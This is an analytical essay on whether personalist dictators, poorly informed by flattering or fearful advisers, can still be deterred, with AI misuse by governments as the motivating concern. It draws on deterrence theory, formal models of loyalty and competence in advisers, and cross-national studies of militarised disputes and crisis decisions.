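# Misinformed dictators and the limits of deterrence: do leaders surrounded by flatterers misjudge risk too badly to be deterred from AI misuse?

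## What deterrence requires a leader to know

Deterrence means preventing someone from acting by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. Governments have long practised it, but the main theories date from the nuclear age, when the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on the threat of retaliation to prevent an attack. Whether such a threat works depends on what the leader who receives it believes. A leader who is wrong about his opponent, his own forces or the likely outcome may go ahead with an act that a better-informed person would have avoided. Dictators are a particular concern because their subordinates often have reasons to hide bad news, and some scholars conclude that such rulers are hard to deter.

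The same concern applies to artificial intelligence. A government could use advanced AI to develop biological weapons, for example, or to attack another country's power grid. One argument for expecting restraint is that rulers want to survive and stay in power, and catastrophic misuse of AI would endanger their survival. But fear of the consequences can only restrain rulers who see the danger roughly as it is.

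### Deterrence, compellence and personalist rule

According to Knopf (2008), in *Wrestling with Deterrence*, most scholars of international relations follow the political scientist Patrick Morgan in defining deterrence as threatening military retaliation to forestall a military attack. The US Defense Department uses a wider definition, "prevention from action by fear of the consequences". The wider definition suits AI better, since the response to an AI-assisted attack might be sanctions or sabotage as well as bombing. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, also distinguishes a deterrent, which persuades an attacker that he will suffer, from a strong defence, which persuades him that he will fail.

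Compellence, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling, is the use of threats to make a state stop or reverse something it is already doing. The United States practices compellence when it presses a government to stop sponsoring terrorist groups. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarizes Schelling's view that compellence tries to change the status quo, while deterrence upholds it.

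Deterrence and compellence are easy to confuse, and the confusion affects the evidence about dictators. In *Why Is Vladimir Putin So Difficult to Deter?* (2023), the Brown University political scientist McDermott argues that leaders like Putin respond poorly to the usual threats. But most of the failures she describes are failures of compellence. Sanctions did not make Putin end the invasion of Ukraine, and neither negotiations nor Donald Trump's threat of "fire and fury" made Kim Jong Un stop building and testing nuclear weapons. A ruler who refuses to abandon a course he has committed himself to may still hold back from a new act for fear of punishment.

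A personalist regime is a dictatorship in which one leader controls appointments, policy and the security forces, and no party or military body can reliably check or remove him. *The Politics of Dictatorship* (Frantz and Ezrow 2011) contrasts it with single-party and military regimes. Every dictator needs the support of powerful people. In a single-party regime they usually sit on the party's ruling body, in a military regime they usually belong to the junta, and in a personalist regime the ruler picks them himself. A personalist regime can still have a ruling party, because dictators often create parties, or ally with existing ones, and then keep them weak. Rafael Trujillo's rule in the Dominican Republic was personalist even though he had the Dominican Party behind him.

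North Korea under Kim Jong Un is the standard present-day example of a personalist dictatorship. Narang and Sagan (2022) call Kim a personalist dictator in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, a collection of studies on newer nuclear powers. McDermott's chapter in the same book adds Mohammed bin Salman's Saudi Arabia and two past cases, Saddam Hussein's Iraq and Muammar Qaddafi's Libya.

Russia is harder to place. In that chapter, McDermott grouped it with China as the kind of autocracy that can rest on strong state institutions, but a year later, in the article on Putin, treated him as a personalist leader. China still has a ruling party with its own hierarchy, although Xi Jinping has gathered far more power than his recent predecessors. Stalin and Mao are also hard to classify. Stalin made nearly all the important decisions himself and often had people killed for disagreeing, yet he governed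 through an enormous bureaucracy, which McDermott thinks gave the system some stability. Nikita Khrushchev falls outside the definition, since his colleagues in the party leadership removed him in 1964. Given these differences, it is best to treat personalism as a matter of degree.

### The deterrence condition

A threat deters a leader when the following holds:

*believed chance of being identified × believed chance of retaliation × loss > gain*

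The chance of retaliation here means the chance that the victim will retaliate once it knows who was responsible. The loss and the gain are the leader's own, as he values them, and may differ a good deal from his country's. Knopf (2013) recounts in *Rationality, Culture and Deterrence* that during the Cold War some analysts believed Soviet leaders cared only about the survival of the Communist Party elite, and that the Carter administration changed its nuclear targeting to threaten that elite and its means of political control.

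Suppose that the true chance of identification is 0.7, the true chance of retaliation is 0.8, the loss is 100 and the gain is 10. The chance of punishment is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the expected loss is 56, far more than the gain. The act would look worthwhile only if the leader believed that the chance of punishment was below 0.10. The gap between 0.56 and 0.10 is the margin for error, or how far a leader can underrate a threat before it stops deterring him. In this example he can underestimate the chance of punishment by a factor of more than five and still refrain.

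However, errors multiply. A leader who puts the chance of identification at 0.3 and is right about everything else still expects to lose 24, so he does not act. If he also puts the chance of retaliation at 0.3, his expected loss drops to 9 and he acts, though neither mistake alone would have been enough. The margin for error also shrinks as the possible gain grows. With a possible gain of 40, he would act if he put the combined chance of identification and retaliation below 0.40, and a fairly ordinary misjudgment could lead him to do so.

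So far the leader loses nothing by not acting. Suppose instead that he expects to lose 50 if he does nothing, perhaps because he thinks a coup is coming, and that the act would remove this danger. Acting is then worth 60 to him, the original gain of 10 plus the loss of 50 he avoids. The expected punishment is still 56, so a perfectly informed leader would go ahead.

| What the leader believes | Identification | Retaliation | Expected loss | Value of acting | Decision |
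|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.7 | 0.8 | 56 | 10 | Refrains |
| Identification is unlikely | 0.3 | 0.8 | 24 | 10 | Refrains |
| Identification and retaliation are both unlikely | 0.3 | 0.3 | 9 | 10 | Acts |
| The truth, with a loss of 50 from doing nothing | 0.7 | 0.8 | 56 | 60 | Acts |

That 50 may come from the opponent itself. A ruler who sees an even chance that his enemies will destroy him whatever he does already expects to lose half of the 100 they threaten to take. This is the assurance dilemma, in which even a credible threat fails if the target expects to be punished after complying. For this reason, Schelling's conditions for successful deterrence, as Lonergan lists them, include reassurance as well as a clear and credible threat. Knopf argues that the George W. Bush administration undercut its own efforts to deter attacks by talking of pre-emption and regime change.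 McDermott suggests offering some rulers a safe exit, like the sanctuary Mengistu Haile Mariam of Ethiopia found in Zimbabwe.

### Four questions for each case

When a dictator starts a disastrous war, the outcome alone does not reveal which of these calculations he made. Four questions help to separate them:

- Did accurate information exist inside the state?
- Did it reach the leader?
- Did he believe it?
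- Would he have acted differently with it?

A misinformed leader acts on a false picture because either nobody in his government had an accurate one or nobody passed it on to him. A disbelieving leader receives an accurate report and rejects it. A cornered gambler understands the danger and acts anyway, because doing nothing looks worse.

A plain message delivered directly to a misinformed leader may be enough to correct him. A disbelieving leader has already heard the message and needs stronger proof that the threat is real. More threats may do harm with a cornered gambler, since they can add to what he expects to lose by waiting.

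The source of an error also matters. Misperception means a gap between what a leader believed and what the evidence available at the time supported, so a reasonable view that turned out to be wrong does not count. Intelligence failures also do not always come from an information pathology, meaning a lasting feature of a regime that keeps accurate information from being gathered, passed upward or believed. If the opponent had not yet decided how to respond, even an excellent intelligence service could have failed to predict the response.

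A leader who looks like a cornered gambler may really be misinformed, because frightened or self-serving advisers can inflate the loss he expects from doing nothing. Only the fourth question brings this out. Among the psychological findings most relevant to deterrence, Knopf singles out the danger of pushing an opponent into the "domain of losses", where people tend to take risks they would otherwise refuse. A leader facing a certain loss of 50 might accept a gamble with an expected loss of 56 even if it offered no gain, so better information would not necessarily stop him.

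### The dispute over dictators

The early theorists of nuclear deterrence mostly assumed a rational opponent. Knopf explains that they had little evidence to work from, because nobody had seen a nuclear war begin and Soviet decision-making was secret. By the 1970s scholars were testing the theory against real crises and questioning the assumption. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis described how leaders fit new information to what they already believe and misread one another's intentions as a result. His account includes democratic leaders, so misperception by a dictator is not by itself evidence that dictatorship caused it.

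Waltz agreed that miscalculation causes wars, but only where the weapons are conventional. He wrote that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 even though it could hope for victory only if a series of possible but not very probable events took place. Leaders take such chances when defeat would be distant and the damage limited. With nuclear weapons, a rough idea of the damage is enough to deter a leader. If he wonders whether he will lose two cities or ten, he already knows that he should avoid the war. In the worked example, raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 0.10 to 0.01, so the leader would have to be almost certain of escaping punishment before he acted.

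Waltz thought that this held for dictators as well. The evidence was largely their past caution. *Rationality and Nuclear Weapons*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, supports Waltz with the example of Saddam Hussein, who did not fire lethal warheads at Israel in the Gulf War. *Nuclear Weapons Proliferation and the Efficacy of Deterrence* reports that Waltz made a similar point about Qaddafi. The argument is strong when the loss is enormous and its source is obvious. It is weaker when a ruler thinks he can hide his part in an attack, because even a huge loss won't deter him if he sees no chance of suffering it.

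Scott Sagan, Waltz's main opponent, objected in *A nuclear Iran*, a debate between the two, that "imperfect, normal human beings inside imperfect, normal organizations" control nuclear weapons, rather than rational states. Much of this objection concerns accidents and the habits of professional militaries, which can cause a disaster even under a well-informed leader. But Sagan also worried about the leaders themselves, and in *Sagan Responds* gave Hitler as an example of one who did not fear the consequences of war. Colin Kahl took a middle position in an exchange with Waltz about Iran. He agreed that a nuclear-armed Iran could probably be deterred from deliberately using the bomb, but denied that having it would make the country more responsible.

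Narang and Sagan later extended the worry to personalist rulers in general. They point out that such rulers are more likely than others to start illicit nuclear programmes, because few people can restrain them, but less likely to complete them, because their bureaucracies are weak.

McDermott's chapter argues that these rulers are generally harder to deter. Few institutions check them, and they rely on relatives and loyal followers, with little expertise available. Their personal traits, such as narcissism and paranoia, shape policy more directly. They also learn badly because people around them are afraid to report failure, and years of agreement leave them less and less aware of what they do not know.

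Even a perfectly well-informed ruler could be very hard to deter, because deterrence depends only partly on information. Silence among advisers can lower a ruler's estimate of the chance of retaliation, but pride affects how much he values what he stands to gain. McDermott argues that personalist leaders will fight for status more readily than for material goods, and that humiliation makes them more likely to seek revenge. Fear of overthrow can make a ruler easier or harder to deter. Unlike a democratic leader, who retires after losing office, a personalist ruler may well be killed. That should make him more afraid of any retaliation that could bring him down, but it also makes looking weak at home more dangerous.

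McDermott returned to the subject in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (2026), asking what would happen if a leader was too arrogant to believe that the other side could retaliate, or had a painful terminal illness and little left to lose. Better information might change the arrogant leader's mind, but it would not give the dying leader more to lose. McDermott also concedes that the usual assumption, that leaders are rational and want to stay alive, may be mostly accurate most of the time.

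The evidence for McDermott's view is suggestive but often indirect. The chapter draws on experiments by Daniel Sznycer and colleagues, who found in a wide range of societies that people's shame closely matched how much they thought others would devalue them. The experiments studied ordinary people, so they are very indirect evidence of how a dictator decides on war. The 2026 article cites simulated war games in which overconfident players were more likely to attack. These are more relevant, though the players did not have a dictator's advisers or fears.

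McDermott cites Mao's 1969 border clash with the Soviet Union and Kim's provocations in 2017 as examples of dangerous risk-taking. Neither led to nuclear war, but McDermott fairly responds that past luck does not guarantee future safety. Still, the two crises are weak evidence of misjudgment, because a leader who comes close to war and then stops may have misread the danger or may have judged accurately how far he could go.

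## Formal models of why rulers end up badly advised

In McDermott's account, fear keeps the people around a personalist ruler quiet. But a ruler who controls every appointment could hire capable people and reward them for speaking up. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of why he often does not. These models can show which assumptions lead to bad advice and whether the same assumptions would also make him misjudge a foreign enemy, though they cannot show what any real dictator knew.

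### Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma

A dictator can make people praise him, but he cannot tell whether they mean it. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) illustrates this with the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every prize, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him. He then knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure. This creates a dilemma, because building up the secret police helps him crush his opponents but can make him less safe in this respect.

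The ruler in Wintrobe's model doesn't know whether his subjects like him, because they are too frightened to tell him. But most of them know little about how a foreign government would respond to an attack. His officials might know, so a model of failed deterrence also has to explain why they would leave him uninformed.

### Why an able adviser is dangerous

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin traced the problem to the ruler's choice of staff. A capable minister is better at recognising real threats to the ruler, but also at recognising when the ruler is about to fall, which is the best time to change sides. Because of this loyalty-competence trade-off, a ruler who is free to appoint anyone may still choose an incompetent loyalist (Egorov and Sonin, *Authoritarian Institutions*, 2024). In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times,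 2013), Sonin called the model a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but poor for precise forecasts.

The 2011 model covered a single contest for power. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, let one contest follow another, to study what they call a degenerate autocracy, where repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. The players are a ruler, an adviser and an opponent who wants the ruler's place. A contest runs as follows:

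1. The ruler appoints an adviser whose judgment is right with probability θ, which can be anything from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (never wrong).
2. An opponent appears. With probability q, the ruler is vulnerable.
3. The adviser receives a signal, "vulnerable" or "safe", which is correct with probability θ. He also learns the reward R that he would get if the opponent won.
4. The adviser tells the ruler what the signal was, truthfully or not.
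5. The ruler either takes a costly precaution or does nothing. He loses power only if he is vulnerable and did nothing.
6. The winner decides whether to execute the loser.

If the ruler survives, an honest adviser earns a wage w and a dishonest one suffers a punishment π. The ruler can tell them apart because the winner always finds out afterwards what the signal was.

An adviser whose signal is "safe" has no reason to lie. If the signal is "vulnerable" and he reports it, the ruler takes the precaution and survives, and the adviser collects w. If he gives a false all-clear instead, he gains R when the signal was right and loses π when it was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it was right is qθ / [qθ + (1 − q)(1 − θ)]. Lying therefore pays only when the reward is greater than

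R\* = w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] × (w + π)

Suppose the ruler is vulnerable in one contest out of five (q = 0.2), the wage is 1 and the punishment is 9. Rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5, so small ones are common and large ones are rare.

If an adviser is right 80% of the time and the ruler is safe four times as often as he is vulnerable, half of the adviser's alarms are false. An adviser who lies after an alarm gives up a certain wage of 1 for an even chance of gaining the offer, R, or losing 9. Lying is worthwhile only if R is above 11, and only 11% of offers are that large.

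When a perfectly informed adviser receives the signal "vulnerable", he knows that a lie will bring the ruler down, so the ruler will not be around to punish him. Any offer above his wage is enough to make him lie, and 82% of offers exceed it. Raising the punishment would make no difference, because the second term of the formula is zero when θ is 1.

| Adviser's accuracy (θ) | Reward needed to betray (R\*) | Chance he lies after an alarm | Chance the ruler loses power | Chance the ruler takes the precaution |
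|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | under 0.1% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 11 | 11.1% | 5.8% | 28.5% |
| 90% | 5.4 | 33.7% | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| 100% | 1 | 81.9% | 16.4% | 3.6% |

With the adviser who is 80% accurate, the ruler loses power 5.8% of the time, 4.0% because the adviser missed the danger and 1.8% because he saw it and lied. With the perfectly informed adviser, the ruler loses power 16.4% of the time, always because the adviser lied. The less accurate adviser is safer because he is never as sure that the ruler will fall, so he is less willing to risk his life by lying. The ruler's risk is lowest when the adviser is about 78% accurate. Below that, the added danger from honest mistakes outweighs the gain in loyalty.

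The drawback of the duller adviser is that he makes the ruler take precautions eight times as often. How much accuracy the ruler wants depends on how the burden of these extra precautions compares with what he would lose by falling from power.

In Wintrobe's account, subjects keep quiet because they are afraid, whereas in Egorov and Sonin's model a heavier punishment makes most advisers more honest. An adviser in the model lies only to profit from the ruler's fall. No one flatters the ruler to please him or suffers for bringing bad news.

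Other models derive a similar trade-off from different assumptions. In Zakharov (2016), *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, based partly on his prospects under another ruler. *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, previews a model he built with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the adviser may seize power himself. In that model, rulers generally pick someone neither too able nor too incompetent, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. A very capable ruler can safely appoint a very capable deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü. A ruler too inept to trust himself in a fight for power, such as Idi Amin in Uganda, may have no regular deputy. The worst-informed rulers may therefore also be the least able to compensate for it.

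### How repression makes advice worse

What a ruler stands to lose depends partly on what he did to earlier opponents. If he executes a defeated rival, he may face no challenger in the next round, and any challenger who does appear is a newcomer. But the execution gives him a lasting reputation as a killer. If he later loses power, the new leader has a strong reason to kill him, because the old ruler would probably kill the new leader if he returned to power.

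In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler with a reputation for killing defeated rivals always executes the loser of a power struggle. A winner without this reputation also executes a loser who has it, unless the loser is likely to die soon anyway. A ruler who has killed can therefore expect to be killed if he loses office. Because he has more to lose, he puts more weight on loyalty and picks less competent advisers.

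Some autocracies can avoid this outcome. Where winners spare losers, a defeated leader can hope to return to power, so he has less to fear and can employ abler people. In nineteenth-century Mexico, 17 of 54 leaders held the post more than once. But in the model the violent pattern is always possible, because a ruler who expects to be executed whatever he does gains nothing by sparing his rivals. The peaceful pattern requires particular conditions, one of which is that repression is not too effective.

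Using the earlier numbers, suppose the precaution costs 10. If keeping power instead of losing it is worth 60 to the ruler, his best adviser is right about 84% of the time. If it is worth 120, that falls to about 81%. Doubling the stakes lowers the quality of advice only slightly in this example, though other numbers could produce a larger drop.

In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler with more to lose makes worse decisions overall, mainly because he reacts more often to dangers that aren't there. In the example, needless precautions rise from 10.5% of contests to 13.3%. His risk of losing power in a single contest falls from 6.2% to 5.8%, because he chooses his adviser to reduce that risk. Egorov and Sonin write that a ruler with a bad reputation runs a greater risk of a fatal policy mistake, but their equations imply the opposite within a single contest.

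That could still matter abroad, because a ruler who wrongly believes a coup is coming may think he has little to lose from a foreign gamble, like the cornered leader who expected to lose 50 by doing nothing. But he would then be mistaken about the danger at home, and he might understand the foreign threat perfectly well.

Some historical evidence supports the trade-off itself. Egorov and Sonin's 2024 chapter cites work by Ying Bai and Titi Zhou on China's Cultural Revolution, when Mao purged the most competent members of the elite and replaced them with mediocre people.

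### From threats at home to threats abroad

Egorov and Sonin write that "our theory is not a theory of war", although the title of their 2026 paper asks about one. In their model, the threat to the ruler is a rival for power who can reward a traitor. A Russian official who kept quiet about Ukraine's strength in 2022 had little reason to expect a reward from Kyiv.

To explain foreign blunders, Egorov and Sonin also claim that a ruler who has filled his government with mediocre loyalists will get poor advice on everything, including matters where nobody could gain by betraying him. This is plausible, but it does not follow from their model.

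Their evidence for it is mostly a list of disasters, including Nicholas II's entry into the First World War, Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and the Argentine junta's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Because they chose decisions that ended badly, the list cannot show how often poorly advised rulers judged a foreign threat correctly and held back. They also concede that one can defend each decision given what the leaders knew at the time. The Argentine junta, for example, had some reason to expect a muted British reaction, so its mistake may not count as a misperception.

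They also cite Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who used the unexpected deaths of leaders to estimate how much individual leaders affect economic growth, and found the most harmful effects among autocrats whom nobody could restrain. This fits the idea that such rulers make bad decisions. However, a ruler can ruin an economy through greed or indifference as well as ignorance, so the finding is only weak evidence that such rulers would misread a military threat.

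The 2024 chapter comes closer to foreign policy when it lists "a looming foreign invasion" among the dangers that a competent subordinate is more likely to notice. The model fits this case fairly well, because an invader can reward a traitor just as a domestic rival can, but deterrence usually involves a ruler who is considering an attack, and the model fits that case less well.

Even if poor judgment at home carries over to foreign affairs, it need not make a ruler harder to deter. Deterrence fails when a ruler underrates the threat, but the dull adviser in the model raises false alarms as well as missing real dangers, so he will often make the ruler overrate it.

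The ruler in the model also allows for the possibility that his adviser is lying. Before he hears anything, he puts the chance that he is vulnerable at 20%. An all-clear from the perfectly informed adviser lowers it only to 17%, because that adviser so often has a reason to lie. The same report from the 80% adviser lowers it to 8%. This ruler is poorly informed but knows it, and Waltz's argument that a rough idea of the damage is enough to deter would still apply to him. A ruler who takes flattery at face value would be more dangerous, but the model does not include one.

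Plotters also differ from foreign governments in that they want to keep the ruler uninformed, while a government trying to deter him wants him to understand its threat and can tell him about it directly. Good advisers still matter, because a threat does not prove that the government will carry it out or be able to identify who was behind an attack. A ruler with mediocre advisers could badly misjudge both.

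Rulers may also change their appointments when foreign dangers grow. Daniel Mattingly, whose work the 2024 chapter describes, studied 12,000 appointments in China's army. He concludes that when a regime's main worry shifts from foreign threats to domestic ones, it favours politically loyal officers over those with combat experience. If the reverse also holds, a ruler who expects a war will look for more experienced officers. The greater danger is a foreign crisis he doesn't expect, after years of worrying about his own generals.

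### When the dilemma arises

Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania is a standard example of Wintrobe's dilemma. In late 1989 he spoke to a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest, on the square where tens of thousands of people had cheered him in 1968. The crowd jeered, which visibly shocked him, and he was executed four days later.

But repression can keep a ruler's opponents uninformed too. People who hide their discontent from the police also hide it from one another, and an opposition that does not know how unpopular the ruler is may be afraid to act. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, therefore ask when the dilemma arises.

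A 2024 working paper of the same title sets out the model in full. Neither the ruler nor the opposition can directly observe whether the ruler is popular. They see only whether people publicly support him. An unpopular ruler falls if the opposition challenges him and he has not mobilised his security forces. Repression makes those forces easier to mobilise, but it also makes people more likely to publicly support a ruler they dislike.

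Suppose a ruler is equally likely to be popular or unpopular. The opposition will challenge him only if he has not mobilised his forces and it sees more than a 30% chance that he is unpopular. If a popular ruler is always cheered and an unpopular one is cheered a quarter of the time, cheering cuts the chance that he is unpopular from 50% to 20%. The opposition then won't challenge him, even if he doesn't mobilise.

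Now suppose that repression is heavier, so that an unpopular ruler would get cheers 80% of the time. Cheering then raises the chance that he is popular to only 56%, which is too low to deter the opposition from challenging him. He must either pay for protection he may not need or gamble that the cheers are sincere. This dilemma arises only once repression passes a certain level.

Very repressive rulers get around their ignorance by mobilising every time, since they lose little by doing so. At intermediate levels of repression, a ruler whose support was doubtful to begin with may prefer to risk not mobilising, and sometimes this fails. Heavy repression can therefore protect a ruler at home from the ignorance it causes. It does not protect him in the same way against foreign threats, because secret police cannot stop an air force.

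### How rulers try to get better information

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, name several ways for a ruler to learn what his subjects think, including a partly free press, secret opinion polls and elections that he controls. All of them have drawbacks. For example, a newspaper that exposes a corrupt governor informs the public as well as the ruler, and may help people organise against him.

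Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Sonin found in 2009 that dictators with less oil allowed more press freedom, a relationship that disappeared among democracies. Dictators without much oil needed their officials to perform well, and a freer press helped keep those officials in line, whereas oil-rich rulers could apparently manage with less information.

Controlled elections can also reveal discontent. A study by Michael Miller, which the 2024 chapter cites, found that autocracies spent more on education and social welfare after a bad election result.

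In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, elections help the ruler mainly by changing what the opposition believes. Suppose again that a ruler would get cheers 80% of the time even if he were unpopular. He could arrange an election that he always wins if he is popular and wins about 54% of the time if he is not. A victory would be just convincing enough to keep the opposition at home, and his chance of surviving without mobilising would rise from 56% to 79%. When a repressive state is neither too easy nor too hard to build, elections can lead to more repression, because a ruler who can persuade people at the polls has less to fear from silencing them elsewhere.

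Informers and secret police tell the ruler things the public never hears. But relying on them means giving them power and a share of the spoils, which is risky when the most common threat comes from inside the regime. In Milan Svolik's data, coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power between 1945 and 2002.

A ruling party can help its leader get better advice by promoting officials for their performance. Ruixue Jia and colleagues found that the Chinese Communist Party avoided the trade-off between loyalty and competence after Mao by moving officials between posts and promoting them within the party. But Victor Shih and colleagues found that personal connections still mattered a great deal at the top, where officials advise the leader on war and peace.

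Consulting several advisers or agencies at once is the remedy that could help most with foreign threats. Egorov and Sonin extend their 2026 model to a ruler with two advisers who receive separate signals. Together the advisers know more than either would alone, and neither can be sure that the other will join a betrayal. The ruler can therefore risk appointing more competent people, though he still chooses less competent ones when he has more to lose.

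The same method could help a ruler judge whether another country would retaliate, provided his agencies work independently. If they all report what they think he wants to hear, they will agree even when they are wrong, and he may take their agreement as confirmation.

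## Comparisons across many states

If fear and flattery worsen the advice a ruler gets, personalist rulers should blunder more often than leaders who hear the truth. Political scientists have looked for this pattern in data on most of the world's countries since 1945. Personalist rulers do start more military disputes, but it is much harder to show that bad information is the reason.

### Why personalist rulers start more disputes

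In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks sorted dictatorships by whether powerful insiders could punish the leader and whether those insiders were mainly civilians or soldiers.

| | Civilian regime | Military regime |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders can punish the leader | Machine (the Soviet Union after Stalin) | Junta (Argentina in 1982) |
| Insiders cannot punish the leader | Boss (Saddam Hussein) | Strongman (Idi Amin) |

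Bosses and strongmen are both personalist rulers. Weeks looked at pairs of countries in each year from 1946 to 1999 and recorded which of them started a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of military force. Juntas, bosses and strongmen all started disputes more often than machines did. Machines were no more likely overall than democracies to start disputes, so a lack of elections does not explain why the other three types started more.

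Weeks gives two main explanations for the behaviour of personalist rulers. First, many of them took power by violence, and people who rise that way tend to think that force works. Second, a boss or strongman has less to fear from his colleagues if he starts a war and it goes badly. In a machine, Weeks told the University of Wisconsin's alumni magazine, On Wisconsin, the leader knows that other top people in the regime could oust him if that happens. Argentina's Leopoldo Galtieri lost power within days of the surrender in the Falklands, while Saddam Hussein ruled for another twelve years after a coalition drove his army out of Kuwait.

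Neither explanation requires the ruler to be misinformed. In the deterrence condition, a taste for force raises the gain he sees in fighting, and weak punishment lowers the loss he expects from defeat. Bad advice would lower his estimate of the chance of retaliation. All three make him more likely to attack, so researchers cannot tell them apart by counting attacks.

Junta leaders answer to fellow officers who can remove them, yet they also start more disputes than machines do. Weeks attributes this to the officers' own views about force. A regime can therefore start many disputes even when some people are not afraid to contradict its leader.

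In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Weeks adds that personalist rulers are more likely to lose the wars they start. Misjudgment could explain this, since a ruler who overrates his army will start wars he cannot win. But a well-informed ruler who expects to survive a defeat can accept worse odds, so he will lose more often too.

A threat to personalist rulers' hold on power should still deter them if they fight because defeat rarely removes them from power, but it may not if they fight because nobody tells them the truth.

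Frantz and Ezrow link foreign-policy mistakes to bad information more directly. In a 2009 paper on "yes men", they argued that advisers in a personalist regime agree with the leader because they owe him their jobs. Senior figures in a ruling party or a junta have some standing of their own, so they can contradict the leader at less risk. Frantz and Ezrow therefore predicted that personalist rulers would make more foreign-policy mistakes.

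To test that prediction, researchers need a way to count mistakes, but outsiders rarely know what a dictator believed. Researchers can count failed ventures instead, but some of these will be reasonable bets that went wrong or long shots that the ruler took knowingly.

### How information reaches the leader

The political scientist Tyler Jost measures something closer to the quality of advice. His book *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) examines the rules that govern how a leader deals with his diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers. Two features matter most: how easily officials can get information to the leader, and whether the agencies can see and challenge one another's information. Jost distinguishes three common arrangements:

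- In an integrated system, the agencies take part in the leader's decisions and share information with each other, so each can expose the others' errors.
- In a siloed system, each agency reports to the leader but not to the others. He hears plenty, but nobody checks it.
- In a fragmented system, the leader shuts the agencies out of his decisions. Officials then have little reason to collect good information, and what they do know often fails to reach him.

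Jost classified the arrangements of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and compared them with the outcomes of international crises. States fell short of their goals in more than half of the crises they initiated, but those with integrated systems were significantly less likely than the others to start a crisis and fail in it.

Leaders accept worse systems for much the same reason they accept loyal but less competent advisers. Well-informed officials can embarrass a leader or help overthrow him. Jost expects a leader who fears his officials to choose a fragmented system if his main concerns are domestic, and a siloed one if he also faces serious threats from abroad. This gives some support to the idea that rulers seek better information as foreign dangers grow.

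Jost's work may also explain why dictators with weak armies start wars. Caitlin Talmadge showed in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that coup-proofing, or protecting a ruler from his own forces, makes those forces fight badly. Jost argues that a ruler who keeps his officials weak and divided also loses the people who could tell him how badly his army would fight.

Some democracies have fragmented systems in Jost's classification, and some dictatorships have integrated ones. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their system from one of Jost's types to another, most of them years after taking office. Mastro (2025) reviews the book in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* and considers its biggest statistical contribution to be the finding that the design of these institutions predicts performance in crises better than regime type does.

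Jost also compares decisions within a single regime, and his most useful pair comes from China under Mao, whom he treats as a personalist dictator. In the spring of 1962, Mao learned that Chiang Kai-shek was preparing to attack the mainland from Taiwan. In an interview, ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost describes a candid debate that included diplomats and generals. The Foreign Ministry suspected that the United States did not support Chiang, and used its channel to the American ambassador in Warsaw to find out. The reply, which President Kennedy personally approved, confirmed the suspicion, and Mao did not use force.

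By 1969 the Cultural Revolution had wrecked the links between Mao and his officials. He expected an ambush on the Soviet border to make Moscow back down. Instead, the Soviet Union escalated, opened a second front and made veiled nuclear threats. Soviet records from before the ambush contain no sign of a planned attack on China, so Mao helped create the danger he feared. Some Chinese diplomats had doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe, but they said so only quietly.

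Mao had judged a crisis well when his officials could speak and badly when they could not. This contrast is better evidence of misjudgment than the border clash alone, which McDermott cites as an example of dangerous risk-taking. Badly informed, Mao misread how Moscow was likely to respond to a border ambush. But the later nuclear threats were a much larger and plainer danger, and China took them seriously and agreed to border talks that autumn.

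In Jost's account, which fits the idea of an information pathology, officials in such a system stop trying to find out what is true and try instead to find out what the leader thinks. If they cannot tell, they write reports so bland that no outcome could prove them wrong. A perfectly rational leader would discount what these officials report, as the ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model discounts an all-clear from an adviser who may be lying. Jost doubts that real leaders discount it enough, because people enjoy good news and readily accept whatever confirms their views.

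China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979 shows that the problem can outlast a personalist ruler. Deng Xiaoping, whom Jost does not classify as personalist, wanted to teach Vietnam a lesson with a short display of military strength. He overestimated the army, which advanced slowly and suffered heavy casualties. According to Jost, Deng probably learned of the army's poor condition in January, shortly before the invasion, mostly through informal channels because people were afraid to speak openly in meetings. By then he had committed himself. Jimmy Carter advised him in person not to invade and warned of an international backlash.

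Jost advises speaking directly to the leaders of such governments, because their officials may distort or withhold a message. Deng heard from Carter directly and invaded anyway, which complicates that advice. But Carter was not threatening to retaliate, so the case shows only that a leader can receive a warning and not be persuaded by it.

Casler and Jost (2025) found in *Lost in Transmission* that poor information-sharing and weak oversight inside a government can also garble the signals it sends to other states. They studied India's negotiations with China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965, using sources from six countries. When a dictator misreads a garbled threat, his opponent's officials may be at fault as well as his own.

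Jost's statistics have some limits as evidence about misperception because they measure whether a state achieved its goals. In the ChinaTalk interview, he warns against judging a single decision by its outcome. Averaging over many crises removes much of the effect of luck, but the average still includes leaders who gambled because they were cornered, and who would often fail even if they knew the odds.

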